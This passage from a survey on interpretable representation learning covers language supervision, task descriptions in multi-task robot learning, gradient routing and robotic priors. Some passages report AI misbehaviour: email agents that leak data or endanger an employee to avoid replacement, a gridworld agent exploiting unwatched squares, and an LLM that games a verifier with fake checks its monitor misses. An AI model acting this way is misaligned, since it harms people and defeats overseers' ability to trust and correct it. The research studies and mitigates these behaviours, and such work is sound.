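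These results show that the explanations can teach people to play, but they are weaker evidence that people understood the agent. The scoring rewarded the same concepts that the explanations taught. More importantly, the model generates explanations from the game situation without using the agent's network. If the agent blocked a winning move for an accidental reason, the user would still read that it meant to block the opponent.

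### Robots and cars that learn from reasoning text

Newer robot models start from a network already trained on language, and other models usually generate their training text. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) studied robots trained to write out a plan, the positions of objects and the next movement before acting. Writing this text improves performance but slows the robot to about one action per second, so they looked for ways to keep the benefit without generating the text at test time.

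In simulated household tasks, training on the text and the actions side by side, much as Kumar and colleagues did, raised success by only 1.9%. Training on the text first and the actions afterwards raised it by 5.4%. Of the methods that used no text at test time, the best put the reasoning before the action in training but randomly left it out of some examples. It succeeded about 90% of the time, roughly as often as robots that wrote out their reasoning. Letting the robot read the reasoning in training without having to predict it raised success by 2.9%. Adding meaningless tokens, which gave the network more computation but no information, lowered success by 3.8%.

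These comparisons support the idea that predicting text improves the representation, but they also show why an auxiliary loss may achieve little. Chen and colleagues suspect that when a robot learns text and actions side by side, it uses largely separate parameters for each, so good features form but the policy doesn't rely on them. They did not examine the network to check this. On real robots with more varied tasks, writing out the reasoning still worked best. The robots trained with random omissions more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle when they did not write out their reasoning.

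Researchers have applied the same approach to driving. *VERDI* (Feng, Mei and colleagues, 2025) trains a car's perception, prediction and planning modules to match embeddings of a vision-language model's reasoning. The car drives without that model, and in simulation its collision avoidance rate improved by 10%. *VLM-AD* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) also uses text only during training, and reports fewer collisions.

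### Critiques and reasons for language models

For language models, the text can be a critique of the model's own answer. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model with 8 billion parameters attempts a problem, a much larger model criticises the attempt, and an auxiliary loss trains the smaller model to predict the criticism. At test time, the smaller model gets one attempt and no feedback. Its accuracy on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers was 88%, compared with 37% after training on reward alone. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the gain over reward-only training was smaller, from 53% to 57%.

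Song and colleagues argue that critiques are most useful when success is rare. A model that solves one problem in a thousand needs about a thousand attempts to learn much from reward, but a critique of any failed attempt can be informative. Their mathematical analysis, which assumes a simplified model and a fixed set of attempts, shows that critiques can shape parts of the representation that reward barely changes. But the experiments measured accuracy, not features, and some of the gain may come from knowledge that the larger model passes on through its critiques.

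In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) describe a closer parallel to the ambiguous odd-one-out task. They trained two copies of a language model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, with affordability as the reason for one copy and American culture for the other. Both copies then learned from identical conversations expressing those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

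Li and colleagues also tested language-model agents that handled a company's email and discovered they might be replaced. Such agents sometimes leaked data or endangered an employee to prevent this. Training on documents that explained the intended values, followed by example conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on example conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, cut the rates to 48% and 14%.

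It is unclear how far this extends. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested different documents, about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. The documents' effects tended to disappear once the model was trained to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. These documents may have been less suitable than ones that explain specific values, but later training might also erase what any such text teaches.

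The meaning of a text also does not reliably indicate what a model will learn. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained language models on one value at a time, using examples of behaviour, and measured how this changed their adherence to other values. The effect on another value had a correlation of only 0.05 with the similarity between the two values' written descriptions, according to a text embedding, and of 0.45 with the similarity between the model's internal activations when it applied the two values. These models did not learn by predicting the descriptions, so the result does not directly test Kumar and colleagues' method. But it suggests that a designer cannot tell from descriptions of what a model was meant to learn which features it has formed.

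## Task descriptions and other metadata

People have to write a new scene description or explanation for each example, but a description of the task often already exists. For example, designers name their tasks, and someone has to tell a household robot what to do. Such a description is metadata, information about a task or a piece of data that is not part of what the agent observes. Instead of predicting text, as in the last section, the agent here receives the description as an input, or the designer uses labels on the data to control which parts of the network learn from it.

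Metadata is almost useless to an agent that learns only one task. If a robot only learns to open a door, the description "open a door" accompanies every observation, so it cannot help the robot tell one situation from another. If the robot also learns to "open a drawer" and "close a drawer", the descriptions show that the two opening tasks share a skill and the two drawer tasks share an object.

Agents usually receive a task number as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the task's own position and 0 everywhere else. The squared distance between any two tasks is then 2, so the vectors don't show which tasks are related. Suppose the vector instead has one entry each for "open", "close", "door" and "drawer". The squared distance is still 2 between tasks that share a word, but it is 4 between tasks that share none, such as opening a door and closing a drawer. This gives the agent some indication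 of which tasks should share features before it has tried any of them.

### How CARE uses a description

Sodhani, Zhang and Pineau (2021), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Context-based Representations*, built a method called CARE on this idea. They tested it on Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Each task gives the agent a list of numbers of the same length, but the numbers that hold a goal's position in one task may hold an object's position in another. A single encoder has to cope with both, and what it learns for one task can damage its performance on the next. CARE therefore uses several encoders, and the description helps determine how much each one contributes:

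1. Each of $k$ encoders turns the current state into a vector $e_j$.
2. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that stays frozen, turns the description into 768 numbers. A small trainable network reduces these to a context vector $c$.
3. The dot product of $e_j$ and $c$ measures how well each encoder's output matches the description. A softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that sum to 1.
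4. The policy receives the weighted sum of the encoders' outputs together with $c$.

In symbols, the weights and the policy's input are

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j\cdot c)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\exp(e_i\cdot c)}, \qquad z = \Big[\,c,\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j e_j\Big]$$

(The published algorithm also passes the sum through a small network before joining it to $c$.)

Suppose three encoders output $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$, and the context vector for "open a drawer" is $(1,0)$. The scores are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the weighted sum is $(1.58, 0.42)$. For "insert a peg", with a context vector of $(0,1)$, the weights are reversed, so the third encoder has the largest weight. "Close a drawer" would probably have a context vector near $(1,0)$, so it would use mostly the same encoders as "open a drawer".

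The weights can also change while the robot is working, because the vectors $e_j$ depend on the state. The reward trains the encoders, the context network and the policy together, without labels for the objects in the scene or a preassigned speciality for each encoder.

### Results on Meta-World

The table gives success rates after 2 million steps of training per task, averaged over ten runs.

| Agent | Ten tasks | Fifty tasks |
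|---|---|---|
| One plain network for all tasks | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| The same, with a learned vector for each task number | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Several encoders, no descriptions | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| One encoder, with descriptions | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| CARE (several encoders and descriptions) | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| A separate agent for each task | 0.90 | 0.74 |

CARE had the best results of any single agent at the time. It did almost as well as a separate agent for each task on ten tasks, but far worse on fifty. Removing the descriptions lowered success more than removing the extra encoders did, but with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05, neither drop was statistically significant on ten tasks. On fifty tasks, only the drop from removing the descriptions was significant.

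Descriptions helped most when training was short. After 100,000 steps per task, CARE succeeded 40% of the time on the fifty tasks and was significantly better than every other method tested. The next best method succeeded 28% of the time.

These figures are somewhat inflated because Sodhani and colleagues report the highest point that each average curve reached during training. Testing CARE every 1,000 steps instead of every 10,000 raised its score on ten tasks from 0.84 to 0.87, because more tests gave more chances of a high score. The number of runs matters even more. One earlier method had a published success rate of 88% from a single run but averaged 61% over ten runs.

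A description can also tell an agent something about a task it has never practised. Sodhani and colleagues trained CARE on eight tasks and tested it on opening a drawer and opening a window. The training tasks included closing a drawer, closing a window and opening a door, so the agent had seen each word separately. It succeeded 30% of the time. FiLM, another method that uses descriptions, succeeded 20% of the time, which was not significantly worse. Two methods without descriptions scored 5% and 10%, but they had no way to identify a new task. CARE's result suggests that some knowledge carried over from the training tasks.

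### Do the encoders stand for objects and skills?

Sodhani and colleagues call CARE's representation interpretable and suggest that its encoders specialise in objects and skills. Their main evidence is a map of how similar the context vectors are for each pair of the ten tasks. Tasks with related descriptions have similar vectors in an agent trained with descriptions, but the pattern is much weaker in an agent trained without them.

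But this pattern came from RoBERTa. A map of RoBERTa's frozen output, before any robot training, looks much the same, so the small network that produces the context vectors only had to preserve the pattern. The comparison confirms that information about related tasks reached the policy, but it doesn't show what any encoder computes.

Similar wording also doesn't reliably indicate which features a robot needs. The descriptions "Push and open a window" and "Push and close a window" differ by one word, yet the arm has to push in opposite directions. The two tasks should share features for locating the window but not for choosing the movement.

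A more direct test would record the attention weights for each task and check whether one encoder dominates in every task that involves a drawer. Switching off that encoder should then disrupt the drawer tasks and leave the others mostly unaffected.

Sodhani and colleagues also tried a version with named encoders. They read the task descriptions, assigned each of nine encoders to a skill such as "open" or an object such as "drawer", and matched tasks to encoders by hand. This version succeeded 80% of the time on the ten tasks. They take this as support for the idea that CARE finds a similar division by itself, but its six unnamed encoders could have divided the work differently. The more useful finding may be that naming the encoders lowered the success rate little or not at all, since the gap between 80% and CARE's 84% is within the margin of error. Assigning encoders by hand does take time,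 though, and the researchers considered it prone to mistakes.

### Does the specialised design matter?

Extra encoders also make a network larger. To separate the effect of size from that of design, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, widened a plain network with three hidden layers to match the parameter count of each of three specialised multi-task designs. The plain network matched or beat all three on Meta-World's ten-task and fifty-task benchmarks. One of the three, MOORE, combines the outputs of several encoders, as CARE does.

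Most of the benefit came from enlarging the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward during training. With a critic 1,024 units wide, shrinking the policy network to 200 units made little difference, but shrinking the critic substantially hurt performance. McLean and colleagues suggest that the critic needs the capacity because it must estimate rewards for many different tasks.

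This weakens the case for CARE's several encoders, but the study did not test CARE itself. In CARE's own experiments, success on ten tasks rose from 76% with two encoders to 84% with six, then fell to 71% with ten. Size alone therefore does not explain CARE's results, although adding encoders enlarges a network in a different way from widening it.

The study has even less bearing on the value of descriptions, because all of its agents received one-hot task numbers. A large enough network can learn from experience that two numbered tasks are related, but it can't infer anything about a new task from its number. In the CARE experiments, the agent with one encoder and descriptions scored 0.79 on ten tasks, compared with 0.54 for the plain agent with task numbers. Neither study tested whether that advantage holds in a much larger network.

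### LEXPOL: choosing among policies

*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Language-Encoded Gated Policy Networks* (Arora, 2025) uses the task description to choose among policies instead of encoders. In its method, LEXPOL, several policies receive the same state and each proposes an action. A language model encodes the description as a vector, a small network turns that vector into weights, and the robot carries out the weighted average of the proposed actions. If two policies propose moving the gripper by 4 and −2 centimetres, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the gripper moves by 2.5 centimetres.

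On Meta-World's ten-task benchmark, LEXPOL had a success rate of 86%, compared with 82% for CARE in the same experiments. On the fifty-task benchmark, the rates were 64% and 56%. Neither difference was statistically significant. A combination of the two methods reached 90% and 68%, but it learned more slowly and was behind both after 100,000 steps per task. LEXPOL used six policies on the ten-task benchmark and ten policies on the fifty-task one. Arora did not compare it with a single policy of the same total size, so part of its advantage may come from the extra parameters.

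Arora ran CARE and LEXPOL under the same protocol. This matters because comparing Meta-World scores from different papers is unreliable, as the benchmark's reward functions changed without documentation. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) reran several methods with both the old and new rewards. One method, PaCo, succeeded 26.2% of the time on ten tasks with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new ones.

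A smaller experiment gives some evidence about what LEXPOL's policies mean. Arora trained one policy to reach a red goal at one end of a T-shaped track and another to reach a blue goal at the other end, then froze both. Given the new task "go to the red goal, then the blue goal", LEXPOL learned to combine them. When LEXPOL instead learned its own policies from scratch, they resembled the same two skills. A person can state what each policy does and check it by watching the policy act, which is better evidence of meaning than similar context vectors. But there were only two skills to find, and the tasks separated them cleanly.

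The account of how the combination works also has a gap. In the published algorithm, the weights depend only on the description, so they should stay the same for the whole task. But Arora's map of the track shows them changing with the agent's position, as they would have to for the agent to switch from one goal to the other.

### Labels that decide where a network learns

CARE's hand-made version tied each encoder to the tasks that mention its object or skill. Gradient routing applies a similar idea to individual training examples, whose metadata might be a topic, a language or a record of what an agent did. The metadata determines which parameters the example can update, but the network does not receive it as input.

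A network learns by computing a gradient, which states how much a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. Gradient routing multiplies each part of the gradient by a mask. In its simplest form, the change to a parameter $w$ after example $x$ is

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, m_w(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size and $m_w(x)$ is the mask. Ordinary training sets every mask to 1. If $x$ carries the label "biology", the mask might be 1 for a small block of parameters and 0 for the rest. The whole network still helps to make the prediction, but only that block learns from the result.

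*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method with a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. Pictures of 0 to 4 could train only the first 16 numbers, and pictures of 5 to 9 only the last 16. A separate network given only the last 16 could redraw 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same output for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation doesn't happen by default, because a network trained on one group of digits can also redraw the other. The labels gave a meaning to each half, but not to the individual numbers within it.

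They also gave a chosen meaning to one coordinate of a language model's internal vector. In a model with 303 million parameters, they blocked the gradient to every other coordinate in layers 6 to 18 whenever the next word was "California". Adding a value to that coordinate afterwards made the model write about California. Unlabelled data doesn't determine which axes a model uses, but here labelling one word was enough to fix one of them.

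But the coordinate's meaning was broader than its label. After "California" and its variants, the words most closely aligned with it included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which the researchers had routed there. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a region contains useful features for the labelled examples, the network also uses them for related unlabelled ones and is less likely to form them elsewhere. This helps when labels are scarce, but a person who reads the coordinate as "California" will sometimes be wrong.

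### Separating wanted and unwanted behaviour in an agent

Cloud and colleagues tested the method on an agent in a five-by-five grid containing a diamond, which it should reach, and a ghost, which it should avoid. In some episodes, the designer could not see which one the agent had reached. The agent could tell in advance which squares the designer could see.

With ordinary rewards, the agent exploited this by avoiding ghosts that the designer could see and going to nearby ghosts that the designer couldn't. Gradient routing gave the agent a diamond module, a ghost module and a gate that combined them. A labelled episode trained only the module for the object it ended at, while unlabelled episodes trained the whole network.

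After training, the researchers used only the diamond module. With labels for 5% of squares, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many labels, and with only 1% it still did better than chance would suggest. The researchers could verify that the two modules had taken on different purposes by switching between them and watching where the agent went. Because this test intervenes on behaviour, it is stronger evidence of meaning than CARE's similarity maps. However, it reveals little about the features inside each module, and it depends on the remaining module acting sensibly alone, which might not happen in larger agents.

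### What it costs to remove a module

Most later work uses gradient routing to remove abilities from language models, such as knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Removal also tests localisation, because if a labelled ability is confined to one module, deleting that module should remove the ability and leave the others intact.

In their first experiments, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to part of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting that part raised the model's loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it had held more than virology. The intended difference appeared only after brief retraining on ordinary text and then on two of the biology examples, when the increases were 0.18 on the biology texts and 0.03 on web text. Results were also sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask.

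In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method by masking parameter gradients directly, as in the formula above, and by training the model to work without the removable part. In one test, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine Spanish to a small block. When 20% of the Spanish text lacked a label, the rest of the network learned as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens (words or parts of words) as an ordinary model would from about 965,000, less than 1% as many. Unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the Spanish block, which directly supports absorption.

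Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. It knew less biology than a model trained without any biology articles, presumably because other articles contain some biology. But it needed about 5–6% more computing power to learn everything else equally well. These models were small, and they measured the models' loss on text, not their ability to do anything dangerous.

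*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gave models of up to 5 billion parameters a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run could then provide different users with different combinations of abilities. When the labels were complete, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on its subject. Deleting all four had little effect on general performance.

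The advantage appeared when half of the labels were missing. On the deleted subjects, the model performed as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a model trained without the labelled data matched one 85% of the way through. Neither figure would be zero even with perfect labels, because a model learns from general text much of what it needs to predict specialised text. The modules increased the number of active parameters in the affected layers by up to 10%. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation survives later training to follow instructions, and they warn that a clean separation may be impossible where a harmful ability overlaps with a useful one.

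In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 8 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to supply both a solution and a program to check it. It could cheat by supplying a check that always passed, removing one of the rules, or solving an easier puzzle. An automatic monitor detected only the checks that always passed.

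When the researchers penalized detected cheating, the model stopped using fake checks but removed a rule in about 26% of attempts. With gradient routing, they kept the reward for detected cheating but let it change only a set of added neurons that could be removed later. With those neurons in place, the model used fake checks in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted them, all kinds of cheating fell almost to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

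This does not prove that the deleted neurons contained a general feature for cheating. The model already earned full reward with fake checks, so training did not push it toward other kinds of cheating, and there may have been no other kinds to remove. Some smaller experiments provide better evidence, because the full model did cheat in ways the monitor missed, and deletion reduced that cheating too. Ward and colleagues still consider their evidence for absorption weak, because the gradients did not separate as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found.

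The model often did worse at its intended task with this method than with a reward penalty. In some settings the full model ended up only cheating, which left no good attempts to learn from. Ordinary attempts also trained both sets of neurons, so some useful skills may have formed in the part the researchers later deleted.

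## Domain knowledge built into the loss or the architecture

A task description helps with one task, but some knowledge applies to nearly every task a robot will face. Objects do not jump across a room, the same push usually has the same effect, and a scene consists of separate objects. A designer can build such facts into training once, without labelling any examples. They can be added to the loss as preferences, which the data can outweigh, or built into the architecture as strict constraints.

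### Four physical regularities as losses

*State Representation Learning in Robotics* (Jonschkowski and Brock, 2014) proposed five facts of this kind, called robotic priors because the designer knows them before seeing any data. Jonschkowski's 2018 thesis, *Learning Robotic Perception Through Prior Knowledge*, gives the fullest account. The simplicity prior holds that only a few properties of the world matter for a task, and the method enforces it by limiting the representation to a few numbers. The other four priors each have a loss.

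Let $s_t$ be the representation at time $t$, and let $\Delta s_t = s_{t+1}-s_t$ be its change over one step. The last three losses compare two moments, 1 and 2, at which the robot took the same action.

| Prior | Fact it encodes | Loss, averaged over the data |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal coherence | Properties that matter change gradually | $\lVert\Delta s_t\rVert^2$ |
| Proportionality | The same action causes the same amount of change | $(\lVert\Delta s_2\rVert-\lVert\Delta s_1\rVert)^2$ |
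| Repeatability | In similar situations, the same action causes the same change, including its direction | $e^{-\lVert s_2-s_1\rVert^2}\,\lVert\Delta s_2-\Delta s_1\rVert^2$ |
| Causality | If the same action earned different rewards, the situations differed | $e^{-\lVert s_2-s_1\rVert^2}$, only for pairs with different rewards |

The exponential measures similarity. It is 1 for identical states and approaches 0 as they move apart.

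Jonschkowski derives these priors from Newton's laws, but the connection is loose. The second law, for example, implies that equal forces cause equal accelerations, not equal movements. The proportionality prior fits his navigation robot well because the robot's actions are commanded speeds. The causality and repeatability priors express determinism more than any particular law of motion.

Suppose a robot moves right from two places in a room and earns a reward only the second time. The table compares three encoders. The total uses Jonschkowski's weights of 5 for proportionality and repeatability and 1 for the other two.

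| Encoder | First move | Second move | Temporal | Proportionality | Repeatability | Causality | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | (0, 0) → (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) → (0, 2) | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 4.54 |
| Regular | (0, 0) → (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) → (0.5, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Collapsed | (0, 0) → (0, 0) | (0, 0) → (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the uneven encoder, the two changes are $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. They differ by $(-0.5, 1)$, which has a squared length of 1.25. The starting states are one unit apart, so their similarity is $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, and the repeatability loss is $0.37 \times 1.25 \approx 0.46$. The regular encoder represents "move right" as the same movement everywhere and has the lowest total loss. The collapsed encoder gives every situation the same representation, which makes three of the losses zero. Only the causality loss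 penalizes it, so the method depends on the robot receiving different rewards in different places.

### Recovering a robot's position from images

Jonschkowski tested the method on a simulated robot in a square room with coloured walls. The robot earned a reward near one corner and a penalty for touching a wall. From 5,000 random actions by the robot, the encoder learned to reduce each image from 768 numbers to two. The resulting states formed a square when plotted, with the robot's two coordinates along perpendicular axes. A ceiling camera and a camera on the robot gave equivalent results, although the ceiling camera's were blurrier.

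The method also ignored seven shapes that moved at random. This test was fairly easy because the shapes differed from their background only in the red channel, so the encoder could avoid them by relying on green and blue.

In an experiment with a toy racing track, the robot controlled a red car while a green one drove at random speeds. When the encoder could use only two numbers, it captured the red car's position and left out the green car. With five, it also captured the green car's position, though more weakly. At nearly the same position and commanded speed, the red car sometimes left the track and sometimes stayed on, partly because the actions were noisy. The causality loss assumes that nothing happens by chance, so it treated the resulting difference in reward as evidence that the situations differed. The encoder used the green car's position to distinguish them, so the prior had introduced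 a spurious correlation.

The representation made reinforcement learning much easier. In a version of the room where the robot could also turn, an agent working from raw pixels usually spun in place or stood still. An agent using the learned five-number representation earned about 430 points per 50-step episode and took about one step longer to reach the goal than an agent that knew its true position and heading. A real robot with four webcams learned from 50 minutes of experience to drive to the right corner while a person walked around the room.

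### Clutter that stays still

In *Unsupervised state representation learning with robotic priors*, Lesort, Seurin and colleagues (2017) tested the same four losses on larger images, mostly of a simulated robot arm reaching for a button. For each image, they found its nearest neighbours in the learned representation and measured how far apart the robot's or hand's true positions were. The table gives the mean squared distance, so lower is better. The first column of numbers shows the best possible score.

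| Images | True positions | Trained on position labels | Four priors | With a reference point | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot in an empty room | 0.172 | 0.185 | 0.253 | 0.217 | 1.7 |
| Arm, with small moving objects | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.099 |
| Arm, with a second arm in a new position in each recording | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.280 | 0.078 | 0.148 |
| Arm, with new colours for everything in each recording | 0.022 | 0.040 | Not given | 0.196 | 0.267 |

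The four priors handled moving objects reasonably well, but they did worse than an autoencoder when a second arm stayed still during each recording. The encoder trained with the priors put each of the 26 recordings in a separate cluster, so images of the same hand position ended up far apart.

The four losses favour separating the recordings. Suppose the encoder adds a different constant to the states of each recording, which it can do by recognising the position of the second arm. The constant cancels out of every $\Delta s$, so the temporal coherence and proportionality losses stay the same. The causality and repeatability losses can only decrease, because states from different recordings are now less similar. The losses would still favour separation with more recordings of the same kind.

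Lesort and colleagues added a fifth loss that pulls together all states in which the hand is at one chosen reference point. This fixed the problem with the second arm but not the one caused by changing colours, which is a common technique for preparing robots to move from simulation to the real world. The reference point is also a kind of label, since something has to tell the robot when it has arrived there. *State Representation Learning with Robotic Priors for Partially Observable Environments* (Morik, Rastogi and colleagues, 2019) combines a related idea, landmarks, with a network that remembers earlier images, for cases where a single image does not reveal the state.

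### Actions of any size

Three of the original losses compare moments when the robot took exactly the same action. This works with 25 possible actions but not with a steering angle, which almost never takes the same value twice. Botteghi, Alaa and colleagues (2021), in *Low Dimensional State Representation Learning with Robotics Priors in Continuous Action Spaces*, instead compare all pairs and weight each by the similarity of its actions, $e^{-\beta\lVert a_1-a_2\rVert^2}$. They also make temporal coherence depend on the size of the action:

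$$L_{\text{temp}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\lVert\Delta s_t\rVert\, e^{-\alpha\lVert a_t\rVert}\big)^2\Big]$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty for a state change of length 1 is 0.82 after an action of size 0.1 but only 0.018 after an action of size 2. The loss therefore penalizes large state changes less when the robot has taken a large action.

Their formula for causality no longer requires the two rewards to differ, so it pushes apart any two states in which the robot acted similarly. In their task the reward depended on progress towards a target, so hardly any two rewards would have been equal anyway. But without that requirement, the losses no longer separate features relevant to the task from other features that vary.

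In simulated rooms, a wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner reached its targets more often with the new losses than with three earlier sets of priors or an autoencoder. The researchers then moved the encoder and policy to a real robot without retraining. The robot coped with lighting changes and an obstacle that suddenly appeared in its path, but they show this only in a video and give no success rate.

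*Integrating Contrastive Learning with Dynamic Models for Reinforcement Learning from Images* (You, Arenz and colleagues, 2022) criticises robotic priors for often requiring considerable expert knowledge, which limits how well the representations transfer between tasks. The evidence on transfer is mixed. In Jonschkowski's room experiment, an encoder trained for one goal worked about as well on three new tasks as encoders trained specifically for them. But when the robot had to control different cars in different episodes, the original method could not identify the relevant car. He had to add a network that detects the current task and another prior, that tasks change only between episodes.

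### Slots for objects

An architecture can require the representation to come in separate pieces, one for each object. The usual design gives the network a fixed number of vectors called slots. As *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) explains, the slots compete for different parts of the image, without any manual annotation. The weight of slot $n$ at image location $l$ is

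$$A_{nl} = \frac{\exp(q_n\cdot k_l/\sqrt D)}{\sum_m \exp(q_m\cdot k_l/\sqrt D)}$$

where $q_n$ comes from the slot, $k_l$ from the image at that location, and $D$ is the length of both vectors. The weights at each location sum to 1, so one slot can gain only if others lose. If three slots have scores of 2, 0 and 0 at a location on the mug, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Each slot then updates itself from the locations it has won, which usually strengthens its claim to them in the next round. Finally, a decoder redraws the image from the slots, and the error in the redrawn image trains the network.

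*SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) introduces an agent that predicts how each slot will change and uses those predictions to practise. The paper compares it with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two leading agents that also learn by prediction, and with a version of the agent that uses an ordinary image encoder. A simulated arm had to reach, push or pick up a target. In one set of tasks the target was red (or the reddest object), and in the other it was the object whose colour differed from the rest.

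| Average success rate | SOLD | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD without slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red target | 89.4% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 55.1% |
| Odd one out | 74.6% | 33.1% | 17.3% | 6.9% |

The slots helped most when the agent had to compare objects. When the target was simply red, DreamerV3 was better at pushing and picking up.

A person can see how this representation divides the scene because the decoder draws each slot separately. One slot holds the green cube, and three others hold parts of the robot. A map of the policy's attention shows which slots the policy uses. In one example, the policy attended to the goal marker 15 steps after it had disappeared from view. The numbers inside a slot are harder to read because they have no labels and may mix colour, shape and position.

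Slots can also make a policy less sensitive to changes in appearance. In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm on four tasks, such as putting cans in a bin, and then added unfamiliar objects or changed the textures. A policy using ten slots succeeded in 41% of attempts, compared with 7% for one using the features of DINOv2, a general vision model. Part of this gap came from training the slots on robot videos, but slots built on DINOv2 without those videos still succeeded in 28% of attempts.

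### Symmetry and relations

A slot agent usually has a symmetry built in as well. It should make no difference whether the mug is in slot 2 or slot 5. If $Z$ is the list of slots, $a$ the action and $P$ any reordering, the network $f$ that predicts the next slots satisfies

$$f(PZ, a) = P f(Z, a)$$

Reordering the input slots reorders the prediction and changes nothing else, so the agent does not have to learn separately how a cube moves in each slot. The SOLD experiments do not show how much this symmetry contributes, because the version without slots lacked both the symmetry and the division into objects.

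Designers can build in geometric symmetries in the same way. If the mug, the laptop and the goal all turn by 90 degrees around the centre of a table, the direction in which the mug should move turns by 90 degrees too. In a network with this constraint, some features are known to rotate with the scene, such as the direction from the mug to the laptop, and others to stay the same, such as the distance between them. A person can then distinguish directions from distances without labelling anything. However, the distance to the laptop and the angle of the mug's tilt both stay the same, so the network may still mix them. The symmetry may also be only approximate, since an arm bolted to one side of the table cannot reach equally far in every direction.

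Relational structure determines which comparisons the network can make easily. SOLD's prediction network alternates between two operations. One links each slot to its own past, and the other links all the slots at a single moment. The odd-one-out task needs the second kind, because an object is the target only if its colour differs from every other object's:

$$\text{target}(x) \iff \forall y \neq x:\ \text{colour}(x)\neq\text{colour}(y)$$

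This rule describes the task, and nobody can read it from SOLD's weights. The attention map shows which objects the policy attended to, but not what it compared.

A logical structure, such as the decision tree that Wen and colleagues used for their household robot, makes the path from features to actions readable, but it doesn't give the features their meaning. The test "the door is open" is useful only if the network already has a feature with that meaning, which in the robot's case came from labelled images. SCoBots similarly apply hand-written relations to objects that an extractor has already identified.

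### When the prior is false

Every prior has exceptions. When a robot drives into a wall, a command that normally moves it produces no change, which violates the proportionality prior. Jonschkowski's method tolerated this because its losses penalize violations without forbidding them, and because collisions were a small part of the data. Exceptions cause more trouble when they are common or happen at the most important moments.

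Jonschkowski's position-velocity encoder, for example, splits its representation into two halves, position and velocity. It computes the position from the image, and the velocity as the difference between the last two positions, multiplied by a constant. The architecture therefore guarantees that the velocity half measures the rate of change of the position half. The losses require positions to vary overall, and both positions and velocities to change slowly.

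This worked well for balancing a pole on a moving cart, but not for a game in which the robot swings a cup to catch a ball on a string. The cup can cross its whole range in a few steps and reverse abruptly, so the slowness prior is false for it. To test the representations, Jonschkowski trained a separate network to recover true positions and velocities from them. The mean squared error for position was 0.0007 for the cart and about 0.06 for the cup. For velocity, it was 0.007 and about 0.65. These errors are on normalised scales. If that means each quantity has a variance of 1, always guessing the average velocity would give an error of 1. Errors were smaller for the ball than for the cup, because the ball moves more smoothly. The agent learned to catch the ball only some of the time.

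Contact between objects causes a similar problem for object-centred representations. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) represents each object by its position, depth, scale, transparency and appearance, which is easier to read than an ordinary slot. The model reconstructed scenes at least as well as DreamerV3 on most measures, including scenes with new combinations of shape and colour. But the policy that used it earned less reward than DreamerV3, and learned only to reach for a block, not to grasp and lift it. Over 39 contacts, the block's features began to shift up to ten frames before the arm touched it, because the arm was near. The researchers suspect that this destabilised the policy, though they trained each version only twice and did not test the explanation. They suggest also giving the policy a running average of each object's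 features, which is itself a smoothness prior.

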